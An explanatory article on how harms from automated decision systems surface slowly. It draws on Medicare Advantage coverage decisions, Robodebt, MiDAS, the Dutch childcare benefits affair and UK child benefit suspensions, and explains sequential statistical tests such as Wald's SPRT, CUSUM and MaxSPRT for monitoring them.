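# Detecting slowly emerging harms from automated decision systems

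## Why do some harms appear only months after a system is launched?

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or steers decisions about individual people, with or without a human sign-off. Welfare agencies use such systems to look for overpayments, and health insurers use them to review requests for care. Some failures are obvious immediately, such as when a program crashes or sends everyone the same absurd letter. Others take months or years to appear, because each decision looks ordinary and the damage shows up later, in records that a different organization keeps. Medicine has long dealt with such delayed harms, and drug makers and regulators keep looking for side effects after a drug reaches the market. This systematic search is called post-market surveillance, and the term also applies to software.

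Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, is a well-documented case. In original Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers to cover people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, counted 33 million Medicare Advantage enrollees in 2024. Almost all of them need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. A denial is a refusal to pay for all or part of the care, and an appeal is a request to reconsider it.

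Insurers also review care while patients are receiving it, but it is hard to know how much of this work software does. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning, but that figure covers a broad range of tasks, not just prior authorization.

### One patient and the records she leaves

Ruth Alder, an invented 81-year-old patient, breaks a hip, has surgery, and on March 1, 2024 moves to a skilled nursing facility for short-term nursing and physical therapy. Her Medicare Advantage insurer uses software that compares her with past patients and predicts a stay of 14 days. Her therapist thinks she needs four weeks. An employee of the insurer follows the prediction, and on March 13 the facility hands Ruth a notice that coverage will end on March 15.

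The notice usually means a move to less intensive care, such as home health services, according to *Appeals FAQs* from Livanta, a company that reviews such cases for Medicare. Ruth can ask an outside reviewer, called a Quality Improvement Organization, to overrule the insurer. She has about a day to do so. According to the advice site Medicare Interactive, the deadline is noon on the day before coverage ends, and the reviewer should decide within two days after coverage ends. If she stays on and loses, she may have to pay for the extra days, according to Medicare's page *Your right to a fast appeal*. Ruth does not appeal. She goes home unable to climb her stairs, falls on April 6, is readmitted to the hospital and dies on July 10.

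The table shows who holds each record of these events and how soon it reaches anyone else. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse, which supplies Medicare data to researchers, gives the timings for hospital claims in *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026) and those for facility assessments in a companion guide (2026). The timings for deaths come from *Death Information in the Research Identifiable Medicare Data* (2022) by ResDAC, a help desk for the same researchers. The reporting schedule for insurers comes from *CY 2025 Part C Technical Specifications* by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

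| Event | Who holds the record | How soon it reaches others |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to end coverage | The insurer | Medicare receives totals once a year, not individual decisions |
| Appeal | The outside reviewer | Within days, but only if the patient appeals |
| Recovery | The nursing facility | Medicare's research database loads assessments monthly; facilities can correct them for up to two years |
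| Readmission | The hospital and the insurer | In original Medicare, 93% of hospital claims arrive by the end of the following month |
| Death | Medicare, from Social Security, claims and family members | Two to three months for the vast majority; the cause of death sits in a separate file |

The readmission row is too optimistic for Ruth. In original Medicare, a hospital has to file a claim with the government to get paid, whereas Medicare Advantage insurers send Medicare a record of each encounter between an enrollee and a provider. They have had to do this since 2012, according to MedPAC's *Assessing data sources for measuring health care utilization by Medicare Advantage enrollees* (2024). *Incorporating Medicare Advantage Admissions Into the CMS Hospital-Wide Readmission Measure* describes how many hospitals must also report the same stays separately, and the hospitals' records arrive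 sooner. *Processing and validation of inpatient Medicare Advantage data* found that 96.6% of the hospitals' records and 85.2% of the insurers' were in place three months after a one-year measurement period ended.

Outside researchers wait much longer. They received preliminary encounter records for 2020 in June 2022, according to ResDAC's *2020 Medicare Advantage (Part C) Encounter Data Now Available*. For 2024, the year of Ruth's fall, ResDAC's *Encounter Carrier* says researchers can request the final file on physicians' services only after December 1, 2027. The files are also incomplete. In *Examining the Completeness of Medicare Advantage Encounter Data*, Yun and Kosar (2024) looked for an insurer's record to match each nursing-facility assessment that followed a Medicare Advantage hospital stay in 2019, and found one for about 82% of the assessments.

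Even complete files would not connect a coverage decision to the readmission and death that followed it. The cause-of-death code gives only a disease or an injury, so somebody has to link the three events, and Medicare does not routinely collect coverage decisions.

### Where the delay comes from

Some harms appear late partly because outcomes take time. Suppose an insurer starts using its software on January 1, and an analyst wants to count how many patients whose coverage ended from January through March died within 90 days. The last patient's 90 days end on June 29. Most of the deaths will be in Medicare's files by the end of September, when the software has been running for nine months.

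Meanwhile, each case looks isolated. Ruth's doctor sees a frail woman who fell. Ruth never learns the insurer's detailed reasons, because a patient gets those only by appealing, as CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* explains. The pattern becomes visible when someone compares thousands of decisions, as the inspector general of the US health department did in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, one step before the decision that affected Ruth, at 19 insurers in June 2024. Together the insurers denied 12% of requests, but individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%. One contractor, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary behind the length-of-stay tool nH Predict, handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves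 denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. No single patient or family could have seen these differences, and the report came out two years after the decisions.

The people harmed also seldom complain. Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024, and KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of them, although insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. For nursing-facility admissions, HHS OIG found that 18% of denials were appealed and that insurers reversed 95% of those. A researcher interviewed by the trade journalist Connole pointed to red tape and to cognitive decline, which leaves relatives to handle the appeal during a family medical crisis. The patients least able to appeal may well be the ones most harmed by a bad decision.

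Finally, small errors become detectable only across many cases. Suppose 20% of patients normally return to the hospital within a month, and the software raises this to 22%. A facility with 50 such patients a year would expect 11 readmissions instead of 10, but chance alone commonly moves the count by about three. Among 10,000 patients, the same error produces 200 extra readmissions against a chance variation of about 40, so it is easy to detect if someone is counting readmissions across all 10,000.

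### Why testing before launch misses such harms

Before launch, a developer typically runs the software on old records and compares its predictions with what happened. Ruth's insurer would compare predicted and actual lengths of stay. The software could do very well on this test and still harm people, because nobody's coverage ends because of a prediction during the test. The old stays are also a doubtful standard, since some ended when the money ran out rather than when the patient could walk.

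Some algorithms have used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. KFF describes a study that found these algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often have lower costs because they have less access to care. Testing the algorithms against cost records would not have exposed the error, because their predictions of cost could still be accurate.

In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) describe monitoring after launch as an afterthought compared with development and testing before it. They also warn against tracking the same accuracy figures used to approve the software. Some of those figures respond slowly when performance declines, and the figures can be misleading once clinicians act on the predictions.

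### What the decision hides

This last difficulty, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, is called selective labels. A "label" is the true answer an analyst would need to check the decision.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients like Ruth, the software picks out the 400 who look strongest on day 14 and the insurer ends their coverage, while the other 600 stay. At 60 days, 240 of the 400 (60%) can walk unaided, compared with 300 of the 600 who stayed (50%). To a manager comparing these rates, early discharge looks harmless, perhaps even beneficial. But if 300 of the 400 would have walked unaided after a full stay, the policy left 60 people unable to walk unaided who otherwise could have. Nobody can observe that figure of 300, because the insurer ended the stays that would have produced it.

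Feng and colleagues describe the same problem using a hypothetical algorithm that predicts nausea after surgery and influences who gets medication. If the algorithm works as expected, patients who receive a given treatment tend to be those at lower risk under it, so measuring accuracy among them overstates it. In simulation, this delayed detection. One remedy is to assign treatment at random, which Feng and colleagues think hospitals might accept because nausea is not life-threatening. Ending rehabilitation at random would be much harder to defend. The other remedy is to reweight ordinary records statistically, but this typically requires that every kind of patient had some chance of either decision, which isn't the case where staff always follow the software.

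Appeals add a second filter. At the inspector general's percentages, patients would appeal 180 of every 1,000 denials and the insurer would reverse 171. Nobody reviews the other 820, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all of those 820 were correct, to 99%, if none were. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so the 95% overturn rate isn't a safe estimate for everyone else.

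### Signals, proof and drift

A signal is a pattern in the data that justifies investigation but does not yet prove harm. One example is the inspector general's finding that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed admission denials. The first reviewers may have applied the rules wrongly, or the original requests may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) relays another possible explanation from the inspector general: Medicare Advantage insurers may be more careful at the first appeal because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

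Evidence on stays cut short, like Ruth's, is thinner. American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) summarizes a webinar by Acentra, one of the outside reviewers. Medicare Advantage patients brought 93% of the appeals Acentra received over discharges from nursing facilities, and it sided with the patient in 48% of those cases. One patient received 12 notices and won 11 times. This account is second-hand. The newsletter also adds that money influences both sides, since patients in original Medicare most often leave on day 20, just before daily copayments begin. The evidence is still easily enough to justify examining the case files, but proof would require either reviewing individual cases against the coverage rules or comparing these patients with similar ones whose care continued.

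A harm can also go unnoticed for months because it grows slowly. If a faulty update pushed an insurer's denial rate from 12% to 20% in a week, a simple chart would show the jump. With slow drift, the rate might rise by only 0.2 percentage points a month as patients, hospital habits and reviewers' trust in the software change, reaching nearly 17% after two years. For an insurer that decides 1,000 requests a month, chance alone moves the monthly rate by about a percentage point, so no month looks unusual compared with the one before.

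Evaluators can detect drift by comparing outcomes with a fixed baseline, the rate expected without the system. If the software was harmful from its first day, a baseline measured after launch will not reveal the harm, because the rate does not change.

### The Collingridge dilemma

While the evidence accumulates, the organization adapts to the system. It signs contracts, cuts the staff who used to do the work and builds the savings into next year's budget. This can lead to entrenchment, where a system is hard to stop or reverse because others depend on it.

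David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), but once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. He gave the example of the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could anticipate the air pollution it would cause.

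Scholars disagree about how strict the dilemma is. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats it as a frequent tension between the conditions for understanding a technology and the conditions for controlling it, since its effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into their routines. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a true dilemma. The weaker reading seems right for automated decisions, because much of the delay in evidence comes from reporting rules that an agency can change. Ruth died within four months of the decision. Medicare's data for that year did not separate denials by type of service. KFF reports that CMS began a pilot to collect that detail only in 2026, with an extension to all plans expected in 2027.

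## How long did harms from past benefit systems go uncorrected, and who had the first evidence?

Four benefit systems show how long a harm can continue before anyone stops it. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded that welfare recipients repay money that many of them did not owe. In Michigan, the MiDAS computer system accused unemployed people of fraud. The Dutch tax authority clawed back childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents. Later, also in Australia, software unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework. The UK's tax authority made a similar mistake with child benefit in 2025 but stopped within three months, which makes it a useful comparison.

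In the table, "first evidence" means the earliest record in anyone's files that pointed to the fault, whether or not anyone read it that way.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Targeted Compliance Framework | UK child benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 | April 2022 | August 2025 |
| First evidence | 2014 | Late 2013 | Late 2014 | April 2022 | 2024 |
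| First public warning | December 2016 | April 2015 | August 2017 | December 2024 | Mid-October 2025 |
| Halt | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 | July 2024 | End of October 2025 |
| Launch to halt | 4 years 4 months | 1 year 10 months | About 6 years | 2 years 3 months | 3 months |
| First evidence to halt | About 5 years | Under 2 years | About 5 years | 2 years 3 months | 10 months or more |
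| Public warning to halt | 2 years 11 months | 4 months | 2 years 2 months | The halt came first | About 2 weeks |

Some of these dates involve judgment. The count for the Targeted Compliance Framework starts in April 2022, when the unlawful cancellations began, although the framework is older. The first evidence for MiDAS is inferred from the number of fraud findings. The Dutch system is counted as halted at the court ruling that ended its harshest rule, although parts of the system lasted longer.

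### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the amount. The tax office held annual income figures. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to disprove the difference, and it demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

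Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses his job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. His annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore records A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. Welfare law based entitlement on fortnightly income, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

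Officials had evidence of both problems before the launch. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated manually. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small discrepancies, but it was reason enough to check their size. In the same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a version that included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed".

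The department had another warning from a pilot in May and June 2015, when about 60% of the 2,600 people in it did not respond, a much higher share than the budget had assumed. The low response rate mattered because the department used the average when nobody supplied better figures. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

The manual version of the scheme started on July 1, 2015. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process did not find all the information staff needed to calculate a debt. The online version started on July 11, 2016. Public criticism grew in December 2016, and the department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix practical problems.

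The department disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. The true error rate could have been far higher, because the 80% included incorrect debts produced by the faulty formula. To measure it, someone would have had to compare a sample of the debts with payslips.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, but officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official did so intentionally, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

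### Evidence in unpublished tribunal decisions

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an agency's decision with its own, had the best outside evidence. In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the later royal commission into the scheme counted 431 cases, some from as early as 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging under the circumstances in another 114 cases.

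Hardly anyone could see this pattern, because the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. If the department had appealed, the cases would have moved to a second level where they became public, but it did not appeal Carney's decisions and went on averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions. A federal court later said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

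Finding the evidence against Robodebt in tribunal appeals required reading the reasons for the decisions, because the rate at which its debts were overturned was not unusual. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that the tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 welfare debts appealed between March 2016 and March 2017, or 36%. Most of those probably had nothing to do with Robodebt, since its debts took at least six to eight months to reach the tribunal. SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports that the tribunal set aside one third of the first 400 or so Robodebt cases. Robodebt debts were therefore overturned about as often as ordinary welfare debts.

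In August 2018 outside lawyers drafted advice that averaging was impermissible, but nobody finalized or acted on it. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method did not comply with the law, and in November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 afterward. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the royal commission's view, become apparent. Not every review produced a debt, but the scheme caused hardship and distress to hundreds of thousands of people.

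### MiDAS

Michigan began using MiDAS in October 2013. The system searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers' reports. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by claimants. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. It also spread wages over weeks in which a person had not earned them, much as Robodebt did.

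By August 2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). That is about 2,400 a month, and news reports at the time described a roughly fivefold rise over earlier levels. The agency's monthly totals would have shown the jump almost immediately. The jump alone does not prove an error, because a better detector would also find more fraud, but the agency could have checked which explanation was right by having experienced staff review a random sample of 100 cases.

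It did eventually recheck them, though only after claimants had sued in April 2015 and the fully automated findings had ended that August. In a first batch of 22,427 cases, reviewers working with the US Department of Labor found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. At that rate, a sample of 100 in late 2013 would have contained about 93 false accusations. (Someone wrongly accused of fraud may still have received too much money by mistake, so these reversals do not mean that nobody owed anything.)

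The first batch's 93% reversal rate was higher than the rate for later cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers another group of about 28,000 cases and gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for those reviewed by that point in 2017. When the agency finished in August 2017, it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). That overall rate is still very high, but applying the first batch's rate to all cases would have considerably overstated the number of errors.

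These 62,000 Michigan cases are unusually informative because they involved people who had not appealed, the group whose denials nobody reviews in Medicare Advantage. In about seven out of ten cases, an agency would have been wrong to take silence as acceptance that the decision was right. The figure doesn't transfer to health insurance, where the decisions and the reasons for not appealing differ, but it shows why an auditor should sample unappealed cases too.

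MiDAS stayed in place after the automated findings stopped. Years later, the agency was still preparing to replace it under a $78 million contract and expected to need two years to put the new system into operation, according to Bridge Michigan.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority checks afterward whether they were entitled to them. From 2013 the authority pursued fraud more aggressively. A risk model scored applications, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Separately, a special team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to their customers as a group.

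A strict reading of the law made the consequences much worse. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and a parent who could not document the full contribution could lose the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €500 might have to repay all €10,000. The authority therefore erred both in how it selected people and in what it did to them afterward.

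In 2014 a team at the Dutch tax authority stopped benefits for families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. The early evidence of harm was in the parents' objections, which accumulated at the authority. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families and in August 2017 called it disproportionately harsh. An in-house lawyer had come to a similar conclusion in March 2017 and advised the authority to compensate parents, but her memo became public only in 2020.

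A monitor that relied on court reversals would have failed here too, but for a different reason than in Australia. The country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, so a low reversal rate would have looked reassuring. The court abandoned the rule in October 2019, and the authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2020 criticized lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. To see the harm, someone had to look at the families' debts, their objections and, in a later study, their contact with child-protection services.

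### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australian jobseekers have to attend appointments and apply for jobs to keep their payments. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* describes how those who don't can receive demerit points and enter a "penalty zone," which can lead to suspended, reduced or cancelled payments. Decision-makers once had to impose these penalties on people who persistently failed to meet their obligations. According to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*, a law passed in 2022 required a human to consider the person's circumstances first.

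The agencies did not update the software to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025), by the charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence, notes that the agencies then introduced a pause, but further errors automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments. The total of 1,009 people is far smaller than Robodebt's, but each lost the income they lived on.

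Statistical monitoring would probably have missed this fault. The software kept working as it had before the law changed, so there was no reason to expect a jump in the cancellation rate. The numbers were also small, at about 36 people a month. Finding the fault required someone to compare the new law with the software's rules, which was possible from the first day. The ombudsman's report describes the problem in its title, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, quoted in Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments*.

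The public learned about it late. The welfare organization ACOSS made an official complaint in December 2024, five months after the 964 cancellations had ended (ACOSS, 2025), and the ombudsman opened an investigation in February 2025. ACOSS had begun criticizing the wider framework much earlier. The Guardian reports that officials also found an IT fault that had led to wrong financial penalties for 1,326 other people. In a second report in December 2025, the ombudsman criticized how the government was compensating the people whose payments it had cancelled.

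### The UK stopped in three months

UK child benefit is a weekly payment to parents, who normally have to live in the country to receive it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, wanted to find parents who had moved abroad without telling it. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, matched benefit records with airline passenger data to identify parents who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, because staff carried out each suspension, but the match determined which parents they looked at.

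The passenger data had obvious gaps. They included people who had cancelled their trips and missed the return of people who flew out but came home by ferry or train, or across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland. HMRC knew that the data could not establish residence. In a pilot from March to December 2024, experienced staff first looked for UK wages in payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended the payments of 3,656 others and found 61% of them ineligible. The pilot therefore produced the first evidence of the later problem, by showing that many matches were false. It also showed that the payroll check caught some of them before anyone lost money.

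For the full launch, HMRC moved that check to the end of the process, because the experienced staff were not available in time and managers thought it too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. HMRC also replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one, containing more than 70 questions, for parents who had traveled to most European countries. The Home Office match now covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that one father lost his payments over a five-day family holiday in Vienna two years earlier.

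HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,000 in the week of October 20. The calls it counted from affected parents equaled 4% of open enquiries in the week of September 15 and 13% two weeks later. HMRC realized around mid-October that it had to act, as calls rose and journalists and members of parliament raised concerns. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 people.

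HMRC's weekly figures imply that stopping after the week when calls first reached 13% would have prevented about 14,200 of the suspensions, or 60%. But the rise in calls was an ambiguous warning, because calls had already reached 10% once in August, when only 871 enquiries were open, and HMRC expected more calls as it expanded. The payroll check would have given clearer evidence. The simplified version that HMRC brought back in late October removed 22% of the cases. If the August cases were similar, a sample of 200 would have included about 44 people with evidence of a UK job.

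HMRC's chief executive gave the final count in a letter to parliament (Marks, 2026). By July 27, 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 parents as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. His monthly figures also show that an early count can mislead. At the end of December 2025, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, which made the exercise look almost entirely wrong, but by February the figure was 41%. It rose because HMRC had cleared the eligible parents quickly and took longer to confirm that others had left.

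### What made discovery quicker

The harm in the UK was immediate and easy to recognize. A parent who has never left the country knows that a letter about their emigration is wrong. Robodebt recipients often had to find payslips from years earlier to check whether the government was right, and many people accused through MiDAS may not have seen the questionnaire. The UK suspensions also came close together, so thousands of people had the same complaint in the same month.

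It also helped that HMRC counted calls about this exercise separately, because total complaints about child benefit would not have revealed the problem. That total did not rise, according to the National Audit Office, because the affected parents were a tiny fraction of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit.

Correction was also relatively easy. HMRC already held the payroll records, and by mid-November it had used them to restore 5,327 payments automatically. Like Australia's government, HMRC had a financial reason to carry on, since the exercise was supposed to save £366 million over five years, but it stopped. It resumed in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week, reinstating the payroll check and giving parents a month to respond before suspending payments.

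One fast case is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most. The visible harm and the separate call count probably explain why HMRC noticed the problem within weeks, but not why it acted.

### Nobody looked, or somebody knew

Better monitoring helps when nobody has looked at the evidence. That seems to be mainly what happened with the Targeted Compliance Framework, where the basic fault was that nobody had compared the software with the law. It seems to have happened in the UK case too. An internal audit found that HMRC staff had dropped the payroll check without a formal risk assessment, and that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. The public evidence is less clear about what officials understood about MiDAS and when, but rechecking a small sample of cases would have removed any doubt within months.

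With Robodebt, by contrast, the department that built the system had the 95% comparison and knew of the legal objection before the launch, and senior officials received further warnings in 2017 and 2018. Another dashboard for the same officials would have added little. The Dutch affair came to resemble Robodebt over time. Until early 2017, possibly nobody had put the objections together. After the lawyer's memo and the ombudsman's report, the authority had an explanation of what was wrong, but the all-or-nothing rule stayed in place for more than two years.

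However, Robodebt officials had kept the income averaging from most of the ministers who approved the scheme and had misled the ombudsman, and the public could not read the tribunal's decisions. The scheme might have ended sooner if the ministers, the ombudsman and the public had received the evidence directly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant welfare decisions, and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions.

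## How can data be tested again and again without constant false alarms?

An independent auditor with full access to an agency's records would still have to decide when a rise in complaints or denials is too large to be luck. Auditors usually use a significance test, in which they calculate how often chance alone would produce a rise at least this large and investigate if the answer is below 5%. A single test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. But a system in use keeps producing data, and an auditor who repeats the test every month risks another false alarm each time.

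Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated testing raises the probability of a false alarm. Suppose two cancer treatments are equally good and researchers test the accumulating results at the 5% level. The probability that they find a "significant" difference at some point is 14% with five tests, 19% with 10, 25% with 20, and 53% with 1,000. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain. The probability would rise even faster if each test used only new data (20 such tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time), because each new test here mostly reuses the old results.

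The simplest correction is a stricter threshold for every test. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, Pocock recommends a threshold of 1.58% for five tests, 1.06% for 10 and 0.75% for 20. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned analyses. The last analysis gave a result that chance would produce about 4% of the time, which would have been significant in a single test but missed the 1.58% threshold. Pocock called the apparent advantage of one combination "interesting but inconclusive."

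This correction requires researchers to decide in advance how often they will look at the data. The statistician Klim McPherson insisted on this in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Deciding in advance is easy in a clinical trial, which has a planned end, but harder with decision software, which may run for years without one.

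### Wald's test

A sequential test is a statistical test that keeps the false-alarm rate under a set limit even when an auditor checks the results repeatedly as data arrive. Abraham Wald developed the first one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

Suppose a welfare agency received an average of five complaints a month about a certain type of decision before it introduced software to make them. An auditor fears that the software has raised the rate by half, to 7.5 a month. Each month she calculates how probable the complaints so far would be at the higher rate, and divides this by how probable they would be at the old one. The result is the likelihood ratio. If complaints arrive independently of one another, its logarithm is

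c ln r − (r − 1)m

where c is the number of complaints so far, m is the number expected at the old rate, and r is the suspected increase, here 1.5. Each complaint therefore adds 0.405 to the sum, and each month subtracts 2.5.

The auditor raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary A. Any series of counts that reaches A is at least A times as probable under the higher rate as under the old one. This holds for all such series combined, so the probability of an alarm when complaints have risen is at least A times the probability of a false alarm. If β is the probability of missing a real increase and α is the false-alarm rate, then 1 − β is at least A times α. Setting A to (1 − β)/α therefore keeps false alarms close to the chosen limit. The same reasoning gives a lower boundary, β/(1 − α), at which the auditor stops and concludes that the rate has not risen. For a false-alarm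 rate of 5% and a 10% risk of missing a real increase, the logarithms of the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25.

The table applies the test to six months of invented complaints. The last column belongs to a later version of the test, explained below.

| Month | Complaints | Total so far (c) | Expected so far (m) | Wald's test, r = 1.5 | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
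| 2 | 5 | 12 | 10 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 9 | 29 | 20 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 8 | 37 | 25 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 9 | 46 | 30 | 3.65 | 3.66 |

Wald's test gives an alarm in month 6, based on the total number of complaints so far. No single month looks alarming, since even at the old rate about 7% of months would have nine or more complaints.

The weakness of Wald's test is that the auditor has to name the size of the increase beforehand. If she had feared a tripling, the sum after the first month would have been −2.31, which is below the lower boundary, so she would have stopped and concluded that nothing was wrong. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a review of drug-safety methods, says the test has limited practical value for unknown drug risks because it requires knowing both the size of the increase and the expected number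 of events.

### CUSUM charts

Wald's test also ends once it reaches the lower boundary, but software that works well in its first year can go wrong in its second. Continuing the same sum doesn't solve this, because earlier good months would offset later bad ones. If the agency received exactly five complaints a month for 20 months, the sum would fall to about −9.5. If complaints then rose to an average of 7.5 a month, the sum would take more than 17 months just to get back to zero.

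A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, prevents this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log-likelihood ratio for month t)

In the complaint example, the sum returns to zero in month 2 and reaches 3.79 in month 6. After 20 good months it would still be near zero, so it would rise as soon as complaints did.

A CUSUM left running will eventually give a false alarm, because it has no rule for stopping and declaring that all is well. Its designer therefore chooses a threshold by the average time between false alarms, such as ten years, instead of capping the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole period.

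Hospitals need a further adjustment, since a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths. A risk-adjusted CUSUM weights each patient's outcome by their predicted risk. If the suspected problem is a doubling of the odds of death, a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64 to the sum by dying and subtracts 0.05 by surviving. A patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29 or subtracts 0.41. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) note that statisticians have recommended such charts for health care because an annual review is poorly suited to rare events. An auditor comparing nursing-home discharges at several insurers would need the same adjustment, since some insurers have frailer members.

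### MaxSPRT

Vaccine researchers rarely know in advance how much a side effect will increase a risk. They therefore use a version of Wald's test called the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which replaces the suspected increase r with whatever increase fits the data best. For counts, that is simply the observed number divided by the expected number, c/m. Substituting it into Wald's formula gives

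c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

when c is greater than m, and zero otherwise. In month 6 of the example, 46 × ln(46/30) is 19.66, and subtracting the 16 extra complaints leaves 3.66.

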